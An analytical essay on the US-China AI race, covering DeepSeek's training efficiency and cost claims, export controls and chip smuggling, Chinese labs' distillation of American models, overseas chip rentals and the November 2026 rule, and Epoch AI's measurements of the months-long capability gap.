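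Much of the saving came from mixture-of-experts layers. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 divides most of its parameters among many small networks called experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to the eight experts with the highest scores for that token, plus one expert that handles every token. As a result, only 37 billion parameters are active for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's largest dense Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters.

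The router can undo this saving by sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Earlier designs discouraged this by penalising the model during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

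DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory needed to run the model. As a language model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. V3 compresses them into one much shorter list and stores it with a little information about position. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, which leaves room on the chip for more users.

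DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubled the H800's top speed and halved the memory the numbers took up. Its engineers kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision to limit rounding errors. DeepSeek said it was the first to show that 8-bit training worked for a model this large.

Tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts, and the H800's links are slow, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program that keeps each chip calculating on one batch while another is in transit. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations, so each chip averaged roughly 340 trillion a second, about 35% of its 16-bit maximum. That is a good result, and several times what Meituan seems to have got from its Chinese chips with LongCat-2.0.

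### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. The total excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek states on the same page of its technical report. It is also a notional rent, not what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. At an illustrative $25,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million.

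The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, which is close to DeepSeek's number.

In Paris on 10 February 2025, Hassabis called the idea that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million on its system "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He said the company seemed to have reported only the cost of the final training round (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He was right about what the figure covers, but DeepSeek had already explained this. People who compared the cost of one run with the entire budget of an American laboratory did the most to mislead the public.

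Hassabis also said that he saw no "silver bullet" in DeepSeek's methods and that Gemini was more efficient for its performance. "We just don't talk about it very much," he added. Google had not published the figures needed to check this. The claim is still plausible, because even a small gain in efficiency saves a great deal of money for a company that trains and serves models on Google's scale.

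### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

The best evidence that the controls affected Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek's engineers. Zhao and colleagues describe designing V3 around the limits of its hardware, including its network. They restricted how many machines could share the work on any one token, which reduced traffic over slow connections. With faster links, they would have had less reason to do this.

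However, the main ideas did not come from China's computing shortage. Google researchers put mixture-of-experts layers into large language models in 2017 and trained much bigger versions in the following years, with some of the best hardware in the world. DeepSeek improved the method, and American laboratories use it as well. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss as a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train it, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3, though gpt-oss is also a much smaller model.

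DeepSeek's V3 looked remarkable in comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train the 405-billion-parameter version, about 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took, and the result was no better. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) caution in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the two runs differ in several ways. Much of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a dense design, so the comparison is stronger evidence that Meta was inefficient than that China was ahead.

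Sanderson and colleagues also ask which improvements a laboratory short of chips can use. They measure an improvement by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. In their experiments on small models, methods that help at any size together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. Methods that depend on scale made the smallest models worse and matched the old methods only as the models grew. The researchers put mixture-of-experts in this second group, with the largest gains above about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. V3 used roughly 30 times that, so DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit, though a small start-up might not.

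Better software can't always make up for weaker hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if the only limit were the time needed to send tokens to their experts and back. On a common type of network that carries 50 gigabytes a second, the round trip takes at least 242 millionths of a second per layer. V3 has 61 layers, so it could generate at most 67 tokens a second. On Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second. Both figures are theoretical ceilings, but they show how much an American company could gain by running DeepSeek's design on better machines.

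With its 2026 models, DeepSeek again got more from its chips and still wanted many more of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, on a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for keys and values. V4-Pro also stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers. Despite these large savings, DeepSeek did not train the model with less compute. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took nearly 10 trillion trillion operations, about three times as many as for V3.

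V4 also provides a result for Neowin's litmus test. DeepSeek concluded that it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implied a lag of about three to six months. That supports Hassabis's estimate for reasoning. But Liang, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors a month later that the company was 12 to 18 months behind, so he may have thought the tests understated the gap.

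### Nobody can observe the gap without controls

The strongest case that the controls failed is that Washington wanted the largest lead it could get, and after three years insiders measured that lead in months. "Before DeepSeek, people thought that Chinese AI models were years behind," Sacks told Bloomberg. If the controls had a large effect, you might expect the gap to have grown while they were in force rather than shrunk.

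The effect of the controls is the difference between the actual gap and the gap that would have existed without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose Chinese laboratories were six months behind in January 2026. If they would have been two months behind with free access to Nvidia's chips, the controls set them back four months. If they would have been three months ahead, the controls set them back nine months, and if they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing. Hassabis's estimate is equally consistent with all three cases. For the same reason, supporters of the controls can't treat the American lead as proof that their policy produced it.

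The earlier belief that China was years behind was an impression and may have been wrong, so DeepSeek's success does not establish that the gap suddenly narrowed. V3 is also a weak test of strict controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rules allowed and the 2023 rules did not. Its success is good evidence that BIS set the 2022 limit badly, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a laboratory cannot buy such chips at all.

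Particular cases of delay are better evidence of the controls' effect than the total gap is. DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei chips, and Lin's team had to test its ideas on small models. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School thought that American policy had slowed the leading Chinese laboratories, although it might harm the United States in the long run. These accounts suggest that the controls probably had some effect, but they don't show how many months of delay the controls caused.

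Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they have less money to spend. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that both export controls and limited capital were holding Chinese laboratories back. The two are hard to separate, because a company that cannot buy the best chips also has less reason to raise money for them.

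A gap of months rules out the most ambitious hope for the controls, that they would keep China years behind on models, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Sanderson and colleagues similarly conclude from their work on algorithms that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it.

### A protected market for Huawei

The argument about Huawei concerns the future more than the present gap. Nvidia's software had kept Chinese customers loyal. Once Nvidia cannot sell to them, they have to help make Huawei's chips usable, and their money pays for the next generation of those chips. Brad Gerstner, interviewing Huang on BG2, spoke of Huawei earning "monopoly profits" in China. Huang did not use the phrase but agreed that Nvidia should be competing there.

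Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei chips had been used to refine V4 after its main training, but that Chinese chips were still struggling with training itself. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of much of its low-level software for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel describe this as an exchange in which Huawei supplies the hardware, and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and the engineers that Huawei lacks. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

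DeepSeek then published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips, on 1 December, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). Other Chinese companies can now use code that DeepSeek has already tested on real customers. DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei hardware, according to *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026), which relays a Chinese newspaper's account from industry sources. The training is reportedly planned for 2027 on the Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). After the failure with R2, a successful run would be an achievement for Huawei.

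The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made them a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei had another reason to find Chinese suppliers after it lost access to TSMC in 2020. Some of its later protection from foreign competition came from Chinese regulators, who discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20.

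That reply is only partly convincing. Years of state support had not persuaded Chinese laboratories to give up Nvidia, as Huang's 95% figure shows. Beijing supplied money and political pressure, but the controls gave customers a reason to switch. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have made AI chips, but with fewer good programmers working on its software.

Huawei is short of chipmaking machines and memory, not customers, so a protected market can quickly raise its profits and improve its software but adds to production only slowly. Letting Nvidia back in would take some of those benefits away from Huawei, while immediately giving Chinese laboratories far more compute. Kahn (2025), in *Trump’s restrictions on Nvidia’s China sales may not be enough*, accepts that the controls encourage China to develop its own technology, but also cites the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles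 Brundage, who thinks that making it harder for China to train models is still worthwhile.

Sacks argued that strict limits on sales to American allies would push them towards Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. One could accept this and still refuse to sell advanced chips to China, as he did at the time.

### Competing on adoption and price

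Some analysts think the gap at the frontier is the wrong thing to measure. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, argues in his Brookings essay *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints on them and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the essay, also titled *China is running multiple AI races*, lists these kinds of progress as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Chan also testified that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI as a tool.

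On this view, a cheap model that is six months old may be worth more than the best one available. A factory automating inspections or a shop answering customers seldom needs the most capable model. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash suits such buyers. It has only 13 billion active parameters, but DeepSeek found that it reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 when given enough time. Anyone can also download it and run it on their own machines.

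American Affairs warns American readers not to see this emphasis on adoption as settling for less, because Beijing may sincerely have chosen it. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, thinks China can pursue both the frontier and wide use, and that wide use may matter more to the rest of Asia. But if China has chosen a different goal, a small gap at the frontier is even weaker evidence of whether the controls worked. The expert interviewed at Harvard held that adoption would decide the outcome and that the controls had slowed Chinese laboratories.

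China's lead in adoption is not certain either. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the global cloud infrastructure market. Chinese companies use cloud services relatively little, which makes it harder to install and update AI systems across many businesses at once.

Wide adoption also takes a lot of chips, and serving new users could leave a team like Lin's at Alibaba even less compute for research. But Chinese hardware is best at serving models, and DeepSeek's compression of keys and values makes serving easier still. Offering cheap models to many users therefore suits the chips China can make, if Huawei can make enough of them.

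## The view that Chinese labs keep up by using American models and chips

Huang and Mensch took China's progress as a sign that it could manage without American technology. Anthropic disagrees in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that Chinese labs have stayed close only because of their talent, their skill at finding loopholes in the export controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. If that is right, an estimate of a six-month gap can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how Chinese labs would do without American models and chips.

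tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, bought training environments (sets of practice tasks for models), espionage and returning researchers, and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers. Chips that Chinese companies rented lawfully do not appear on either list, although a rented Blackwell chip is as American as a smuggled one.

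The two writers want American companies to slow down for safety, so they ask how a slowdown would affect the gap. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and could advance at half the American pace on their own, with borrowed American models and chips supplying the rest. The gap then stays at six months as long as the borrowing continues. If the Americans stopped advancing and the borrowing also stopped, Chinese laboratories would need a year to catch up. If the Americans kept advancing but cut off the borrowing, the gap would grow by six months every year. A laboratory that was six months behind but could match the American pace without help would catch up in six months if the Americans stopped. The figure of one half is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

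*America First*, an essay on a Substack newsletter, suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the American models might slow both countries without a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, described a Chinese strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen advances would keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five, a difference of about three years. These figures are a blogger's guesses, and even the smaller gap is longer than Hassabis's estimate.

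### How a model learns from another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. American companies do not show customers these probabilities, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A Chinese laboratory that pays for access gets only the text, so it trains its own model to predict that text.

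In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's own researchers later had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models on it. Both cases come from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

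This saves compute because the teacher's owner has already built a model that can find good answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The student can learn from a stored answer many times, and its developers can use the same answer to train later models. The teacher also runs on American machines. A June report from the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that this frees Chinese developers' own limited compute for other work, and that other Chinese companies can then distill from the first one's model.

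Training on another model's answers takes little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on that many tokens would take about 0.3% of the operations used to pretrain V4-Pro. A thousand H800 chips, working as efficiently as DeepSeek's did on V3, could finish in about a day.

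That makes one of Anthropic's arguments doubtful. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. A lab does need those chips to build a student model capable enough to benefit from distillation, and for the training that follows. But the copying itself needs so few that chip controls could hardly prevent it.

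### The accusations of 2026

Hassabis had alluded to the practice at Davos in January, when he said DeepSeek's work was not "de novo", or from scratch. American companies made more specific accusations the following month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. OpenAI's memo described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Google's security researchers documented similar attempts on Gemini.

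On 23 February, Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic also accused operators it linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign using almost 25,000 other accounts.

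| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thought it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

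In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a completed response, which would give another model worked solutions to learn from. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide a model's training. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

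*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for tighter export controls. It is also the only party with records of the traffic, and it explained how it traced the accounts, in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. Its evidence that the exchanges took place is better than its evidence of how much they helped those companies.

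The US government then made the same accusation on a larger scale. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described industrial-scale campaigns that let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It lists which American model each company had pursued since late 2024, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

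According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it gave as $5.6 million. The claim could be true of the whole project's cost, but it does not show that DeepSeek misreported the chip-hours behind the figure.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Its regulators had taken a different line in private when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing, according to AsiaOne's report. Distillation is legal, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers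 from using their models' outputs to train competing systems. Eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation in a manufacturing policy published in January 2026, but Chinese government documents do not tell companies to distill American models.

Two details limit how much these accusations can explain about Hassabis's estimate. His six-month estimate referred to ByteDance, which is not among the six companies in the advisory or the four in Anthropic's disclosures. ByteDance may have distilled American models without getting caught, but the published evidence does not explain its position. Anthropic also dates the Alibaba campaign, by far the largest, to between 22 April and 5 June 2026, too late to have affected the gap Hassabis described in January.

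### How much capability distillation transfers

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Benchmark scores cannot resolve the disagreement, as SCSP acknowledges in its report, because they do not show whether a model learned to program from Claude or on its own.

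One experiment gives a rough idea of what distillation can achieve. In early 2025, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several Qwen models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5%. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% and 33.8%, but 83.9% on an easier set of mathematics problems. A student model can therefore learn a narrow skill cheaply, but a small one cannot learn everything its teacher can do. Both R1 and Qwen are Chinese, and DeepSeek had full access to R1, so a laboratory working only from Claude's text might do worse.

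Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold overall when the student model has to do well on a broad range of tests, though it describes the evidence as patchy. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If, for illustration, distillation made a lab's compute go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two-and-a-half-fold. The essay argues that distillation probably doesn't save enough compute to make up for the whole difference. It adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well elsewhere, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

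Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, and he thinks it could meaningfully improve a model. But he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and probably the work of a small team. He adds that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He does not think distillation is crucial to Chinese laboratories' post-training results, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

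His main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to come from the model itself, because it needs to correct its own mistakes. Generating them uses most of the computing power, and Claude cannot do that for a Chinese laboratory.

Distillation can still help a student model get started. If the model never solves a problem, it has no success to learn from, and a few solutions from a stronger model may provide some. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, argues that laboratories can do without even this help. A laboratory can have its own model try each problem many times, keep the correct answers and train on those, though this takes some compute. The post argues that the main difficulties are designing varied tasks and reliable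 checks, and concludes that cutting off access to Western models would not much harm Chinese reinforcement learning. However, Claude could also supply some of the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic accused the laboratories of using it for both. The post's argument therefore applies less well to tasks and grading than to solutions.

Chinese labs also have strengths that they could not have copied. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the computation needed for attention by an order of magnitude because they were short of compute. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. So both countries borrow, but a lab at the frontier has less to learn from a model several months behind it.

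The documented Chinese projects suggest another limit, the age of the American models they use. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan published work in which GPT-4o, then almost two years old, planned tasks for groups of AI agents. A model may learn something useful from one that old, but it will not learn what the newest American models can do. For that, a laboratory needs continuing access to the latest releases, which an American company could restrict to selected customers.

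Lambert doubts that access restrictions can work completely, because any company that sells a model to the public has trouble knowing who is using it. He thinks limiting chip sales would have far more effect. tilmanr and Schaeffer singled out distillation from their list partly because they considered it fixable, so they disagree with Lambert about both how much a crackdown could achieve and how much distillation matters.

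### Smuggled chips and the Blackwell reports

Chips are the other American input, and reinforcement learning makes them more important. Court cases give a minimum for how many enter China illegally. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports. If each chip cost $25,000, that would be about 6,400 chips, or three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

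Prosecutors alleged much more in March 2026, when they charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, but not the company itself. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have had the processing power of about 173,000 Huawei 910Cs, roughly a fifth of the number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. The range is wide enough that smuggling could have been either a minor help to Chinese labs or one of their main sources of good hardware.

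The evidence that any leading Chinese model was trained on smuggled Blackwell chips comes mostly from anonymous sources. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them to develop its next model. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of the kind of smuggling described. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

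DeepSeek released V4 two months later. Its 4-bit parameters suit Blackwell chips, which fits the official's account, but they suit Huawei's Ascend 950 equally well, and a developer can choose the format to suit the chips that later users will have. The minutes of Liang's meeting with investors suggest an upper limit on the number of Blackwells. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 Hopper chips in May and most had arrived in the previous two months, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that. At two and a half Hoppers to one Blackwell, it could have had fewer than 4,000 Blackwells while it was training V4. A few thousand chips would be consistent with both reports, and could still have mattered a great deal to a company of DeepSeek's size.

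### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company willing to train its models abroad could rent chips there instead of smuggling them into China. Since 2009, BIS had treated the sale of computing time as a service, not an export. In May 2025 it warned that renting out chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence could require a licence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

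The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, among other Chinese companies, were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. DeepSeek was an exception, it reported, because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to a much smaller customer, the Shanghai company INF Tech. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips that Aolani Cloud was to install in Malaysia.

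These reports are directly relevant to Hassabis's six-month estimate because he considered ByteDance the strongest company in China. ByteDance does not appear in the distillation accusations, but it had access to better chips than it could buy in China, and it could pay for them. Renting chips may therefore explain its position better than copying American models does. This access also made the chip shortage much less severe for ByteDance than for a start-up in Beijing.

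### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed most of this route in November. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Owners of chips already abroad also need a licence to start using them this way. The requirement applies even if the chips are inside a foreign-made server.

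"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the performance score in the export rules. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. So do 200 of Nvidia's B300s, which would fill fewer than three of its 72-chip racks. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 scored about 2.7 times the limit. A laboratory with 760 H200s could repeat V3's training in about five months, but it would need more than 20 years to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, the size Liang attributed to the largest American models.

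An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could perhaps rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be little use for a large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results. It would work much better for serving customers, testing ideas on small models or generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since those jobs divide easily into independent pieces.

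BIS also added a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert the chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The exemption covers only this licence requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to count the compute it provides to Chinese customers.

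Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS's main means of pressure is the supply of new chips. That would be a serious threat to operators that plan to expand, but less so to those content to run their existing chips until they wear out. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and operators will probably use their comments to contest the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites.

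Enforcement will depend heavily on what exporters know. A chip seller may not know who will rent computing time two years later, and a Chinese parent company can be hard to identify behind a foreign subsidiary. Data-centre operators know their customers best, but they also earn money from them. BIS's disputed claim that some earlier rentals were already illegal may still frighten operators into compliance.

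BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely point out that others wrote a regulation they have to enforce, and this may indicate disagreement within the administration about how strictly to apply it. On 5 December the rule was 16 days old, and existing customers still had more than two months before the deadline. The new limit had not affected the Chinese models available by then, which may have relied heavily on the rentals it was meant to stop.

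## How far Chinese models trail by measurement

Hassabis named no test when he estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models trailed by about six months. Several organisations have tried to measure the gap, and their results for that month are mostly a little higher, at around seven to nine months.

### How Epoch AI turns test scores into months

No single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) can track the gap for long. According to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it cannot separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on over 45 of them according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*.

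It can do this because many models take overlapping sets of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. With enough results like these, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder FrontierMath is, and can place a model on the same scale even if it has taken only one of the two tests. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

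Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and counting the time since the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In January 2026 the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score was 144.0 until 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. No Chinese model had matched o3 by January, so the gap was nine months on the day CNBC released its Hassabis interview.

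A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, then drops suddenly. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The smallest gap since 2023 was four months and the average was seven. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Small choices in the method make a large difference to the measured gap. Qwen3-Max scored 1.5 points below o3. If Epoch AI had counted a difference that small as a tie, the gap in January would have been six or seven months instead of nine. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, includes the 152.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released only the month before.

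### Converting points into months

The lag can also be estimated from the gap in points. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best American score in January 2026 was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 8.7 points above Qwen3-Max. At 14 points a year, American laboratories would take about seven and a half months (8.7 ÷ 14 × 12) to gain 8.7 points.

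That is shorter than the nine months found by matching dates, but converting points into time can also give a longer gap. Epoch AI's newest comparable figure, from 29 May 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months.

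The methods disagree because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose a single release in March raises the best American score from 150 to 158, and the best Chinese model scores 150 in July. The best American score was last at 150 four months earlier, so matching dates gives a gap of four months, while converting the 8-point difference to time gives seven. A small American improvement followed by a long wait, which is roughly what happened with o3, has the opposite effect, because the time since the release grows while the difference in points stays small.

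Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the May figure reasonably approximates the gap between the countries. But American companies also publish open models, and the figure covers only a few months, so it does not show that the gap fell from seven months to four. An earlier open-weight comparison by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and about 7 points, so if anything, open models had slipped back slightly by May.

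### Whether six months was fair in January

Other evaluators also found a gap somewhat longer than six months. For most of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put China's leading open-weight models six to ten months behind closed frontier models, according to NDTV. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it weaker than GPT-5 and even Anthropic's older Opus 4 at multi-step programming and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, almost eight months before the CNBC interview.

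Hassabis's estimate of six months was therefore fair, though at the short end of what the measurements support. Seven or eight months would have been a better single figure. The measurements also support his more important claim, that China was not one or two years behind. He was talking about ByteDance, and none of CAISI's evaluations focused on that company, so his estimate may have been more accurate for ByteDance than these figures suggest. But he could also see Google's unreleased models, which should have made the gap look longer to him than to outsiders.

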